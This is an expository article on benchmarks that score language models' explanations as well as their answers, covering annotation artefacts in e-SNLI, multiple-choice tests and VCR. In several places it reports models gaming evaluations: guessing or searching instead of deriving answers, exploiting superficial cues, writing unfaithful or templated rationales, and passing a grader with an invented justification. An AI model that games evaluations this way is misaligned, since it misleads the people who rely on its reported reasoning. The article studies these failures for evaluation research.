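# Evaluating language models on their explanations as well as their answers, and annotation artefacts in explanation benchmarks

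## Explanations, answers and annotation artefacts: the terms and the problem

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for comparing AI models. Most benchmarks for language models score only whether the final answer matches the answer key. Fewer also score the reason a model gives for its answer. This reason, called an explanation or *rationale*, may be a sentence or two of text or a set of words highlighted in the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and found that people had written or marked the explanations in more than 90% of them.

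Researchers became interested in scoring explanations because a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, which an answer key cannot detect. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct came from guessing, enumeration or numerical search where the problem called for a derivation. The audit flagged a larger share of solutions on harder problems, from 2.2% on textbook problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts.

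Whether a solution counts as cheating can depend on what the item is meant to test. One problem discussed by Ren and colleagues asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, got roughly 200,162, and multiplied nearby primes together until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as cheating because a search replaced the number theory the item was supposed to test. A mathematician might disagree, because a number has only one prime factorisation and a matching product therefore proves the answer. A panel of three language models made these judgements at scale. It agreed with human experts on about 75% of solutions, and it missed more bad routes than it wrongly flagged.

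Their remedy is a *joint score*, which gives credit only when both the answer and the reasoning pass. Other joint scores multiply a mark for the answer by a mark for the explanation. Using a joint score can change how models rank. GPT-5.5 leads Kimi-K3 on plain accuracy (48.1% to 46.9%) but trails it on this joint score (38.0% to 41.7%).

### How the data gives the answer away

The problem is older than these models and is easiest to see in a simpler task, natural language inference, where the goal is to label how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis definitely false, and neutral otherwise. For example, the invented premise "A girl in a red coat is feeding ducks beside a pond" entails "A person is outdoors", is neutral towards "The girl is waiting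 for her brother", and contradicts "Nobody is near the pond". For the last pair, a good free-text rationale would be "The girl is a person, and she is near the pond", and a highlighted rationale would be the words "girl", "beside a pond" and "nobody".

The best-known dataset for the task is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, which holds about 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online, read photo captions and wrote three new sentences for each, one per label. People who have to write many such sentences quickly fall back on tricks. They make the caption vaguer to write something true, and add a motive the photo cannot show to write something that might be true. To write something false, they deny the caption or say that everyone in it is asleep.

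Each trick leaves a pattern in the wording that correlates with a label. Such a pattern is an *annotation artefact*, a regularity that comes from how people wrote or labelled the data and predicts the correct response without the intended reasoning. A *shortcut* is a rule a model uses to exploit an artefact or some other superficial cue. In the pond example, the artefact is that "nobody" tends to appear in contradictions, and the shortcut is "if the hypothesis contains *nobody*, output contradiction". This rule labels the pond pair correctly without using the premise.

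In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured how well rules of this sort predict the labels. They trained a simple text classifier, which treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. This kind of test, called a *partial-input baseline*, withholds part of the input to measure how much of the score does not depend on that part. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet the classifier labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied kinds of writing, the classifier got about 53%, against a baseline of about 35%.

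The words that predict each label match the workers' tricks. "Animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment, "because" and "favorite" to neutral, and "nobody" and "sleeping" to contradiction. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is another clue, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short. SNLI's instructions may be partly responsible. Their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and the workers seem to have followed it. A newer analysis, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), found that the phrase "nobody is" always appeared with contradiction.

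Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full models, which received both sentences, relied on the same cues. They split the test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. The strongest model they tried scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This gap suggests that the model used the cues but does not prove it, because the items the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons. The cues are also difficult to remove from the data. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a cue for the other two labels. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on items written by GPT-4, compared with 72% on SNLI's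 own.

### Current models without the question

The matching experiment for multiple-choice tests hides the question and shows only the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) found that language models given only the options and a few worked examples beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons. Newer models also do well without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve models on three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

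Such a score is harder to interpret than it was in 2018, when the classifier could do little more than count words. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 of the reasoning traces that models produced while answering without seeing the question. Some relied on a superficial cue, such as picking 1.5 because it looked the "messiest" of the numbers. More often the traces recalled facts about the options, eliminated false ones, or worked backwards to the missing question. Among the ARC traces that guessed at a question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of those that reached the right answer and 9% of those that didn't. Inferring the question from the options is a skill that deserves some credit. However, the models may have seen the questions in training, and interpreting the traces this way assumes that they accurately record how the models got their answers, which is itself a claim about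 explanations. The traces passed three standard checks, and Balepur, Desai and Rudinger treat them as soft evidence.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) measured the distinction. It counted an item as flawed only if models got it right from the options alone and inferred a question that did not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of items without seeing the question, but only 6% counted as flawed.

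Artefacts have not gone away. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option from the options alone. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of academic knowledge where chance is 10%. They suspect that wrong options written by language models make the problem worse. The model also reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the commonsense test HellaSwag, compared with 87% on the original. The clean-up had targeted what models could do when prompted, and the trained model could still use the cues that remained.

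Models can answer many questions in image benchmarks without seeing the images. The same small model got 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about pictures and diagrams, with neither the picture nor the question. When only the image was removed, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice items in the related benchmark MMMU, according to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025).

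A low blind score applies only to the model tested. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a set of legal questions filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20.4% correctly from the options alone. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, answered 51.5% correctly. Blind scores can also overstate how much a model infers from the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the same items, but it answered A on 92% of them, and A was correct for 29%.

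### Correct reasons and true reasons

Scoring the explanation seemed to avoid this problem. A blind guess among three labels is right a third of the time, but a correct explanation is very hard to produce by luck, and it usually has to mention the part of the input that the shortcut doesn't use. Early evidence was encouraging. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, found that a hypothesis-only model got 66 of 100 labels right but produced correct explanations for only about 7.

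But "correct" can mean two things for an explanation. *Plausibility* is how convincing or correct it seems to a person. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what led the model to its answer. An explanation can have one without the other, even when the answer is right. In all four rows below, the model has output "contradiction" for the pair about the pond.

| What produced the label | What the model wrote | A correct reason? | Faithful? |
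|---|---|---|---|
| The girl's presence, set against "nobody" | "The girl is a person near the pond." | Yes | Yes |
| The word "nobody" alone | "The girl is a person near the pond." | Yes | No |
| The word "nobody" alone | "Hypotheses with *nobody* in them are contradictions." | No | Yes |
| The word "nobody" alone | "Ducks feed only at deserted ponds." | No | No |

The first two rows hold the same sentence, so even a careful expert cannot separate them by grading the text. The difference lies in the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also give a faithful account of the reasoning that led it to a wrong answer, and cites experiments in which explanations of wrong answers often persuaded people.

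Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, concluded that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to check its explanation would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, even when the rating form asks about faithfulness. Reference explanations written by people are also unsuitable, since they record what a model *should* have relied on. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system and make better decisions, even though every highlight misreported what the model had used. The worst case they describe is a judge who reads a convincing but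 unfaithful explanation of why a program rated a defendant likely to reoffend.

The argument is hard to refute, though it has limits. A rater may still catch some unfaithful explanations, such as one that argues for a different label from the model's own, but a rating cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. That requires an experiment on the model. If the premise about the girl is changed to "The pond lies deserted", the correct label becomes entailment. A model that relies on the word "nobody" will still output contradiction, which shows that the explanation in the second row of the table is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to pass every such test, so they propose judging faithfulness by degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task.

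Another approach measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. This is *simulatability* in the sense used by Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, and the observer, a person or a second model, is the *simulator*. The simulator must predict the model's output even when that output is wrong, so the measure does not reward a model for sounding like a person who knew the right answer. The measure has its own weakness, *label leakage*, in which an explanation reveals the answer by restating or signalling it. For example, "The hypothesis contradicts the premise" lets any simulator name the label but gives no reason for it. Leakage alone does not make an explanation bad, since a good reason often points to its conclusion. Recent results with this kind of test are fairly favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found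 that models' explanations of themselves help others predict their behaviour, although about 7% of those from frontier models led every predictor to the wrong answer.

### Three ways to game an explanation score

Some benchmarks avoid grading free text by asking the model to choose from several rationales. This format has all the weaknesses of multiple choice. If the correct rationale for the pond pair is the only one that mentions both a girl and a pond, a model can find it by matching words, and a joint score will then reward two shortcuts instead of one.

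When the model has to write the rationale itself, it can fill in a template. "The premise says X, so it cannot be that Y" fits almost any contradiction once the label is known, and a lenient grader may accept a bare restatement of the label. Templates are hard to penalise because genuine explanations use them too. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that explanations in natural language inference naturally follow a few patterns, and they advise dataset makers to accept structure where the task produces it.

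Graders can also be fooled. Automatic measures that count the phrases shared with a human explanation can be satisfied by imitation, and Hase and colleagues observe that they favour a text supporting the human's label even when the model chose another. Human readers can be swayed by an appealing explanation. A model judge with a marking scheme checks only what the scheme lists, as shown by a control experiment in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning. The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on all 522 tasks with the images and other media removed. It passed 67 of them at least once in three attempts, though only 4 on all three, which is about what luck would give on two-way questions. One task asks whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor. Without the image, the model answered no and added that the conductor was too far away. It had no way to judge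 the distance, but the response passed because the marking scheme's only criterion was the answer "no".

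## e-SNLI: explanations for inferences between sentences

To build the e-SNLI dataset, Camburu and colleagues paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to explain the label of every sentence pair in SNLI. They collected one explanation for each of about 549,000 training pairs and three for each of about 20,000 validation and test pairs. It was the largest set of free-text explanations in Wiegreffe and Marasović's review. Models can often predict SNLI's labels from the hypothesis alone, so researchers could use e-SNLI to test whether the hypothesis alone also predicts the explanations.

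### Highlighting first, then writing

The workers saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. They first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote an explanation that contained at least half of those words. The rules differed by label:

| Label | Words to highlight | What the explanation had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that the premise does not repeat |
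| Contradiction | At least one in each sentence | At least one conflict |
| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only | At least one unsupported detail |

The web form rejected explanations shorter than three words, copies of either sentence, and explanations containing only highlighted words. Camburu and colleagues also wanted each explanation to make sense on its own, so they preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

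Some of these rules may have made the explanations easier to predict. The workers already knew the label, so they were justifying it rather than working it out. The rule for neutral pairs steered them towards the words of the hypothesis. A self-contained fact about who can knit is also true regardless of the premise.

The 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each. A preprint of the paper gives 860, and Wiegreffe and Marasović repeat that figure when they warn that data from a small pool of annotators can reflect those annotators' habits. The higher figure must be a misprint, since it would imply about 5.4 million explanations. The warning still partly applies, because the standard deviation was 403, so some workers must have written far more than the average.

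Many workers copied the entire premise and hypothesis into templates. Common templates were "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs, "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment, and "It can either be [premise] or [hypothesis]" for contradiction. Camburu and colleagues considered these explanations uninformative, so they listed templates (56 by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count) and searched the dataset for explanations within ten edits of a filled-in template. Workers then wrote new explanations to replace the 11% found this way.

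To measure quality, Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand. An explanation that gave only *k* of the *n* reasons a pair required scored *k/n* of a point, and an uninformative template scored zero. The final error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% on entailment, 9.38% on contradiction and 7.26% on neutral pairs. SNLI has roughly equal numbers of each label and the three rates average about 12%, so the overall figure can be right only if the sample contained few entailment pairs.

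Entailment was the hardest label to explain. Workers had to give a complete explanation, but they had an incentive to be brief and often gave one reason where the pair needed several. In many entailment pairs the hypothesis also repeats part of the premise almost word for word, which leaves little to explain.

### Explaining without the premise

Camburu and colleagues' main evidence that explanations are harder to produce through shortcuts came from a partial-input baseline. They trained a network to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone. An encoder converted the sentence into 4,096 numbers, from which a decoder generated an explanation one word at a time. Both were LSTMs, networks that process text in order and were standard before the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Separately, they trained the same kind of encoder to predict the label. They checked both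 networks on the first 100 test items, grading the explanations by hand with the same partial credit as before.

The label network got 66 items right, and the explanation network scored 6.83. Camburu and colleagues concluded that, for this architecture, spurious correlations were about ten times as useful for producing correct labels as for producing correct explanations.

However, the factor of ten is too high. The label score includes the roughly 33 points that random guessing would earn. The explanation network also generated explanations poorly for reasons other than the missing premise. A comparable network given both sentences scored only 49.8, so the missing premise accounts for less than half of the explanation network's shortfall from 100.

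It is fairer to compare the share of its full-input score that each network kept without the premise. On the same 100 items, a network with the same type of encoder and both sentences got 80 labels right. After subtracting the 33 expected by chance from both label scores, the hypothesis-only network kept 70% of that performance, while the explanation network kept 14%. By this measure, explanations were still harder than labels to get right without the premise, though by a factor of about five.

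Even this estimate is rough. If each explanation were simply right or wrong, a score of 7 out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. Neither network was fully optimised. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu's doctoral thesis, notes that the label network was not tuned and that the explanation network was still improving with size when the researchers stopped enlarging it. The grading also involved judgement. For a premise about a female doctor reading manuals with her assistant and a hypothesis about a man eating, "A man is not a woman" earned full marks, while "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously" earned none.

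In *INTERACTION*, Yu, Cristea and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a small Transformer, using the same grading scheme. They again graded the explanations for the first 100 test items, but their label scores come from the whole test set. The table's last column subtracts chance from the label scores and treats chance as zero for explanations.

| Experiment | Output | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | Share kept |
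|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues, LSTM | Labels | 66 | 80 | 70% |
| Camburu and colleagues, LSTM | Explanations | 6.83 | 49.8 | 14% |
| Yu and colleagues, Transformer | Labels | 65.43 | 78.98 | 70% |
| Yu and colleagues, Transformer | Explanations | 42.87 | 57.45 | 75% |

In this repetition, the advantage of explanations disappears. Yu and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion because they compared the raw ratios. The hypothesis-only network reached 83% of the full label accuracy and 75% of the full explanation score. After subtracting the points that guessing earns on labels, its share of the label accuracy is lower than its share of the explanation score.

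It is unclear why the explanation score rose from 6.83 to 42.87. Transformers write better, and Yu and colleagues may have graded more generously, but either change should also have raised the score with both sentences, which rose only from 49.8 to 57.45. The description of the experiment is also somewhat unclear, because the network is described in one sentence as seeing only the premise, although Yu and colleagues' question was about the hypothesis. Their result makes the original factor of ten unsafe to quote, but it is too uncertain to establish that explanations are as easy to fake as labels.

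Models are also likely to score well without the premise, because once they have guessed the label, the hypothesis often determines most of the explanation. Any premise that contradicts "Nobody is near the pond" must put somebody near the pond, so "Someone is there, so it can't be true that nobody is" will be correct for almost any such premise. Neutral pairs are easier still. For the hypothesis "the couple is married", Yu and colleagues' system generated the explanation "not all couples are married". The system was given the premise, in which a couple walk hand in hand down a street, but the explanation doesn't use it.

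Nobody appears to have published results for a current language model on the explanation half of this test. A current model would probably explain much better than the networks of 2018. Models can often infer a missing question from the answer options, and they might reconstruct a missing premise in a similar way. The model's score would depend heavily on whether the grader required details that only the premise supplies.

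### The label inside the explanation

Camburu and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the human explanations, without either sentence of the pair. It predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. A network with the same kind of encoder was less accurate, at about 84%, when it was given the two sentences instead.

This need not be true of explanations in general. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Someone who saw only the explanation could not tell which label it supported. But a worker might also explain the contradiction by writing that the park cannot be empty of people when a woman is there, and the word "cannot" reveals the label.

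Most e-SNLI explanations are of this more revealing kind. People tend to explain neutral pairs with "doesn't mean", contradictions with "cannot", and entailments with "is a" or "implies". A model that picked the label by a shortcut can therefore add the matching phrase afterwards.

The same weakness affects systems that explain before they answer. Camburu and colleagues first built a network that predicted a label and then explained it. It correctly explained only 34.68% of the 80 items it labelled correctly, so a joint score would have been about 28 out of 100. They then reversed the order, so that one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from that explanation alone. The best version scored 64.27 on explanations, but its label accuracy was about two points lower. Camburu and colleagues argued that a correct label from this system deserved more trust because it was more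 likely to be based on the right reasons.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020) disputed this in *NILE*. They argued that the first network must infer the correct label before it can write an explanation for it. The form of the explanation can then reveal the label, and the second network only has to recognise that form. The second network's label does depend on the explanation, but perhaps not on the reason the explanation gives.

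Kumar and Talukdar tested this idea on their own system. For each pair, three copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each wrote an explanation for a different label. A classifier then read the pair and the three explanations and picked a label. Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a randomly chosen one that argued for the same label about a different pair. The classifier's accuracy fell only from about 92% to between 88% and 90%, when it should have fallen sharply if the classifier had used the content of the explanations.

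They then retrained the classifier to rate the right explanation above random ones of the same form. Accuracy stayed at about 91% with the proper explanations but dropped to between 32% and 35%, roughly chance, with swapped ones. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the classifier could still have other biases, but a benchmark could easily check its own grader in the same way, by swapping explanations between items with the same label. If the scores barely change, the grader is responding to the form of the explanations.

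The scores in Kumar and Talukdar's human evaluation also depended on how they combined the graders' judgements. Five people judged explanations for the first 100 SNLI test items. One version of the system scored 82.4 when Kumar and Talukdar averaged the judgements, but only 69 when they required all five people to agree.

A newer experiment suggests that the human explanations still reveal the label to current kinds of model. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, added explanations to 840 e-SNLI pairs and measured how well various models then predicted the labels. Some explanations came from e-SNLI's workers, and others came from language models instructed not to reveal or hint at the label. For small classifiers trained on the explanations, the human ones raised accuracy by about 29 percentage points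 and the generated ones by 8 to 19. For larger language models that received the explanations in a prompt, without training, the human ones raised accuracy by about 15 points, while the generated ones lowered it by 7 to 16.

Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the generated explanations clashed with the larger models' own reasoning. Label leakage is at least as likely a cause of the difference, since only the human writers were free to signal the label. The results on a second dataset, of health claims, are consistent with leakage. Its human explanations summarise medical evidence instead of arguing for a logical relation, and they improved the small classifiers by only about 3 points. However, the experiment can't separate leakage from quality, because the human and generated explanations differed in both.

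### Auditing the human explanations

A benchmark that compares a model's explanation with a human one assumes that the human one is sound. Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, examined that assumption by translating explanations into formal logic. They looked only at entailment pairs in e-SNLI. For each, they treated the premise and the explanation together as the starting assumptions and checked whether the hypothesis strictly followed. The results for e-SNLI were:

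| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| Valid, with nothing superfluous | 31.37% |
| Valid, but with a redundant statement | 31.37% |
| Invalid, but repairable by adding a plausible assumption | 17.65% |
| Logical error | 9.80% |
| No recognisable argument | 9.80% |

In the paper's e-SNLI sample, 62.74% of the explanations were logically valid. The paper is best known for concluding that most human explanations are invalid, but that conclusion comes from an average over e-SNLI and two datasets of science questions, which need longer chains of reasoning.

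The sample was small. Valentino and colleagues describe drawing 100 items from each dataset, but every e-SNLI percentage is a multiple of 1/51, which suggests that the figures were calculated from 51 items. Two annotators judged an overlapping set of items and agreed on the verdict for 75% of those from e-SNLI.

Strict validity is also a demanding standard for everyday explanation. People leave out what they expect the reader to know, so an explanation that needs one obvious extra assumption may still be good. If such explanations count as acceptable, the remaining failures come to 19.6%, almost exactly the error rate Camburu and colleagues found for entailment, although the two groups used different criteria.

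The redundant explanations may matter more for scoring. "A violin is an instrument" supplies the fact that connects a woman playing a violin to a woman playing an instrument. "People are bandaging an injured head wound" only repeats the hypothesis that people are bandaging an injured head. It is valid, because any statement follows from itself, but it gives no reason for the inference. A model trained or graded on such examples can do well by restating the hypothesis.

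Re-annotation did not remove the templates. In a later paper that Wiegreffe and Marasović cite, Camburu and colleagues reported that e-SNLI's explanations still largely followed 28 templates, each tied to one label. For example, "X is another form of Y" signals entailment. They now called the templates a natural consequence of the task, and Wiegreffe and Marasović ask how these templates differ from the ones the filter had removed.

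One difference is what fills the slots. The rejected templates copied in whole sentences, so they added only the label to the pair. A template with short slots can hold a real reason. "A violin is an instrument" follows a pattern, but the worker still had to find the two words that mattered and state how they were related. Because the pattern reveals the label but the reason is in the slot words, a useful grader has to check those words against the particular premise and hypothesis.

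Evaluations may also need to score each label separately. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023), which measured how much human explanations help models in five datasets, suggests that e-SNLI's workers may have explained the three labels in different ways. The collection rules would encourage this. If so, an average score over all three labels can hide the fact that a model does well only where the explanations are most formulaic.

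### Does learning to explain reduce reliance on artefacts?

Researchers also hoped that explanations would improve the answers, because a model that learns why a label is correct might depend less on words like "nobody". Camburu and colleagues' results gave little support to this hope. Training their network to explain as well as label left its accuracy on SNLI essentially unchanged, at 83.96% compared with 84.01%. On MultiNLI, which the network had not trained on, accuracy went from 57.0% to 57.2%. Among the MultiNLI items that the network labelled correctly, only 1.92% of the explanations were right, and most were nonsense or off topic. Kumar and Talukdar's systems, built on pretrained models, later gave correct explanations for more than 70% of the MultiNLI items they labelled correctly.

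Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the idea directly. They trained more than 700 models from three families (BART, T5 and GPT-2), with between 140 and 774 million parameters. Some models learned to output only the label, and others the label followed by an explanation. Training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs.

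They measured reliance on artefacts mainly with "hard" test items, in which the usual cues point to the wrong label. For example, a pair containing "nobody" would be hard if its label were entailment. They also measured the gap in performance between these items and "easy" ones, in which the cues point to the right label. In addition, they used outside test sets that experts had designed to detect reliance on superficial rules.

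With little training data, explanations often helped. The largest GPT-2 model, trained on 1,000 pairs, scored 50.5% on the hard items with labels alone and 3.6 points higher with explanations. Explanations also reduced the gap between its scores on easy and hard items by 8.5 points, from 36.1. With more data, explanations tended to hurt. The smaller BART model lost 4.5 points on the hard items at 10,000 training pairs and 2.8 at 100,000. The larger BART model gained 2 points at 1,000 pairs and showed no clear change at 100,000. Within a family, larger models generally benefited more. Results were mixed for the T5 models and for a second task, answering commonsense questions.

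Ross and colleagues tested whether any extra text would have produced the gains. They shuffled the explanations so that each accompanied the wrong pair, then trained the larger BART model on 1,000 examples. Accuracy on the hard items fell by 2.5 points instead of rising by 2, so the content of the explanations mattered. The kind of explanation also mattered on the commonsense questions, where explaining why the right option was right improved accuracy on hard items by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other options were wrong reduced it by 3.7.

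It is not clear why more data should turn a benefit into a harm. A model trained on many examples may learn to pick the label from an artefact and then fill in the matching template, which satisfies both parts of the training without connecting them. The models could do this because they generated the label before the explanation.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion, stated in their title, *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They planted the cues in the training data themselves, which may account for much of the disagreement. A planted cue is unrelated to the human explanations, so learning to write those explanations directs a model towards other parts of the input. SNLI's natural artefacts are harder to separate from good reasons. "Nobody", for instance, is a superficial cue for contradiction, but a correct explanation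 of the pond example also has to mention it.

*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) reported gains from putting explanations in the prompt instead of training on them. A prompt holds only a few examples, so the result is consistent with Ross and colleagues' finding that explanations help most when data are scarce.

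## Visual Commonsense Reasoning: choosing an answer, then a reason

Grading written explanations by hand is slow, so most of the e-SNLI experiments relied on about 100 graded items. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) avoided hand grading by making the explanation multiple-choice too. In its benchmark, Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a model is given a film still and a question about it. The model picks one of four answers, then one of four rationales. Zellers and colleagues preferred this format to written responses because the automatic measures of the time often scored incorrect machine-written text above correct human text.

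VCR has about 290,000 questions on 110,000 images from more than 2,000 films. Crowd workers saw each still with captions from the surrounding clip and wrote one to three questions about it, each with an answer and a rationale. Software had already outlined the people and objects in the image, and the workers referred to them with tags such as "person1". About 38% of the questions ask why or how, and many others ask what someone is doing or what will happen next.

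In one item, person1 is pointing a gun at person2, and the question is why. The correct answer is that person1 and person3 are robbing a bank and person2 is its manager. The correct rationale is that the background contains something like a bank vault, and person3 is waiting beside it for someone to open it.

### Three scores

VCR has a score for each stage and a joint score:

| Score | What the model receives | What it must get right | Chance |
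|---|---|---|---|
| Q→A | The image, the question and four answers | The answer | 25% |
| QA→R | The image, the question, the *correct* answer and four rationales | The rationale | 25% |
| Q→AR | Both stages in turn | The answer and the rationale | 6.25% |

In the rationale stage, the test supplies the correct answer even if the model has just chosen a different one. Suppose a model chooses one of the wrong answers in the bank item, that person1 is protecting his daughter. It still gets the bank robbery answer to justify and can earn full marks for the rationale. QA→R therefore doesn't measure whether a model can justify its own answer.

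The joint score partly corrects for this because it gives credit only when the model's first choice was right, so the answer supplied in the second stage matches the one the model chose. However, the two stages don't have to use the same network. Zellers and colleagues trained one network to choose answers and another to choose rationales, and most later systems did the same.

The rules on the benchmark's official leaderboard, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, require a system to choose its answer before using the rationales, because the rationales leak information about which answer is correct (label leakage). To discourage cheating, the submission format includes the system's rationale predictions under each of the four possible answers.

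### Adversarial matching

Wrong options that people write tend to contain artefacts, as SNLI's hypotheses did. If a machine writes them, a model may learn to tell machine writing from human writing. Zellers and colleagues used neither. Every wrong option in VCR is the correct option from another question, chosen by a procedure they called adversarial matching:

1. They split the data by film into 11 parts, so that no response appears in both the training and test sets. They then divided each part into groups of about 3,000 items whose responses use the same kind of pronoun, because a "he" among three "she"s could give the answer away.
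2. For each question, they rewrote the tags in the candidate responses to refer to people and objects in that question's image.
3. A first network estimated how relevant each candidate was to the question. This was a version of BERT, a language model from Google, trained to tell a question's real response from a random one.
4. A second network estimated how similar each candidate was to the correct response, meaning how likely it was that one of them entailed the other. Its training data came mainly from SNLI and MultiNLI.
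5. They combined the two estimates into a weight for every pairing of a question with a candidate.
6. An algorithm found the set of pairings with the highest total weight, giving each question one wrong response and using each response once.
7. They repeated the matching until every question had three wrong responses. In the later rounds, a candidate also lost weight for resembling a wrong response the question already had.

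The weight for pairing question *i* with the response to question *j* is

W(i,j) = log P_rel(q_i, r_j) + λ log(1 − P_sim(r_i, r_j))

Here q_i is the question, r_i is its correct response, and r_j is the candidate. The first term favours candidates that seem relevant to the question. The second penalises candidates that mean the same as the correct response, since these would also be correct. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

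The table uses an invented example to show how the two terms interact. It has three questions and three candidates taken from elsewhere in the same group. Each cell gives the candidate's relevance, then its weight.

| Question (and correct answer) | "Her train is about to leave." | "She has had bad news." | "She has just seen her sister." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is person1 running? ("She is about to miss her train.") | 0.90 → −0.57 | 0.50 → −0.70 | 0.70 → −0.37 |
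| Why is person2 crying? ("She is watching a sad film.") | 0.40 → −0.93 | 0.80 → −0.23 | 0.30 → −1.21 |
| Why is person3 waving? ("She is calling a taxi.") | 0.80 → −0.23 | 0.20 → −1.62 | 0.90 → −0.12 |

The two sentences about trains mean nearly the same thing, so suppose their similarity is 0.99 and every other pair's is 0.10. With natural logarithms and λ = 0.1, the weight in the first cell is log 0.90 + 0.1 × log 0.01 = −0.11 − 0.46 = −0.57. In the other cells, the penalty is only about 0.01.

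If candidates were assigned by relevance alone, each question would get its most relevant one, and the running question would have two correct answers. With the penalty, that set of pairings has a total weight of −0.92. The best set has a total of −0.83. It assigns "She has just seen her sister" to the running question, "She has had bad news" to the crying question and "Her train is about to leave" to the waving question. The waving question gets a less relevant candidate so that the running question can have a wrong one.

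To choose λ, Zellers and colleagues had workers solve 100 items at each of several settings. They chose 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales, where people got roughly 90% right. At 0.01, the penalty in the example would shrink from 0.46 to 0.05, and the matching would give the running question a second correct answer. This is less likely with thousands of candidates, but the lower setting still protects much less against duplicate rationales.

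After matching, every response appears four times, once as the correct option and three times as a wrong one, so a model gains nothing by learning that certain sentences or styles of sentence tend to be correct. But matching doesn't make the wrong options fit the question as well as the correct one, because a worker wrote the correct response for that question and image, while the wrong ones are the best available from a few thousand others. A model may still be able to find the closest fit from the text, for example by looking for words shared by the question and an option.

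### Scores without the image

Zellers and colleagues checked for both weaknesses with partial-input baselines. They trained BERT on the options alone, then on all of the text without the image, and compared the results with those of their own system, R2C, which used the text and the image. The scores are percentages on the test set.

| System | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.25 |
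| BERT, options only | 27.7 | 26.2 | 7.3 |
| BERT, all text but no image | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| R2C, text and image | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

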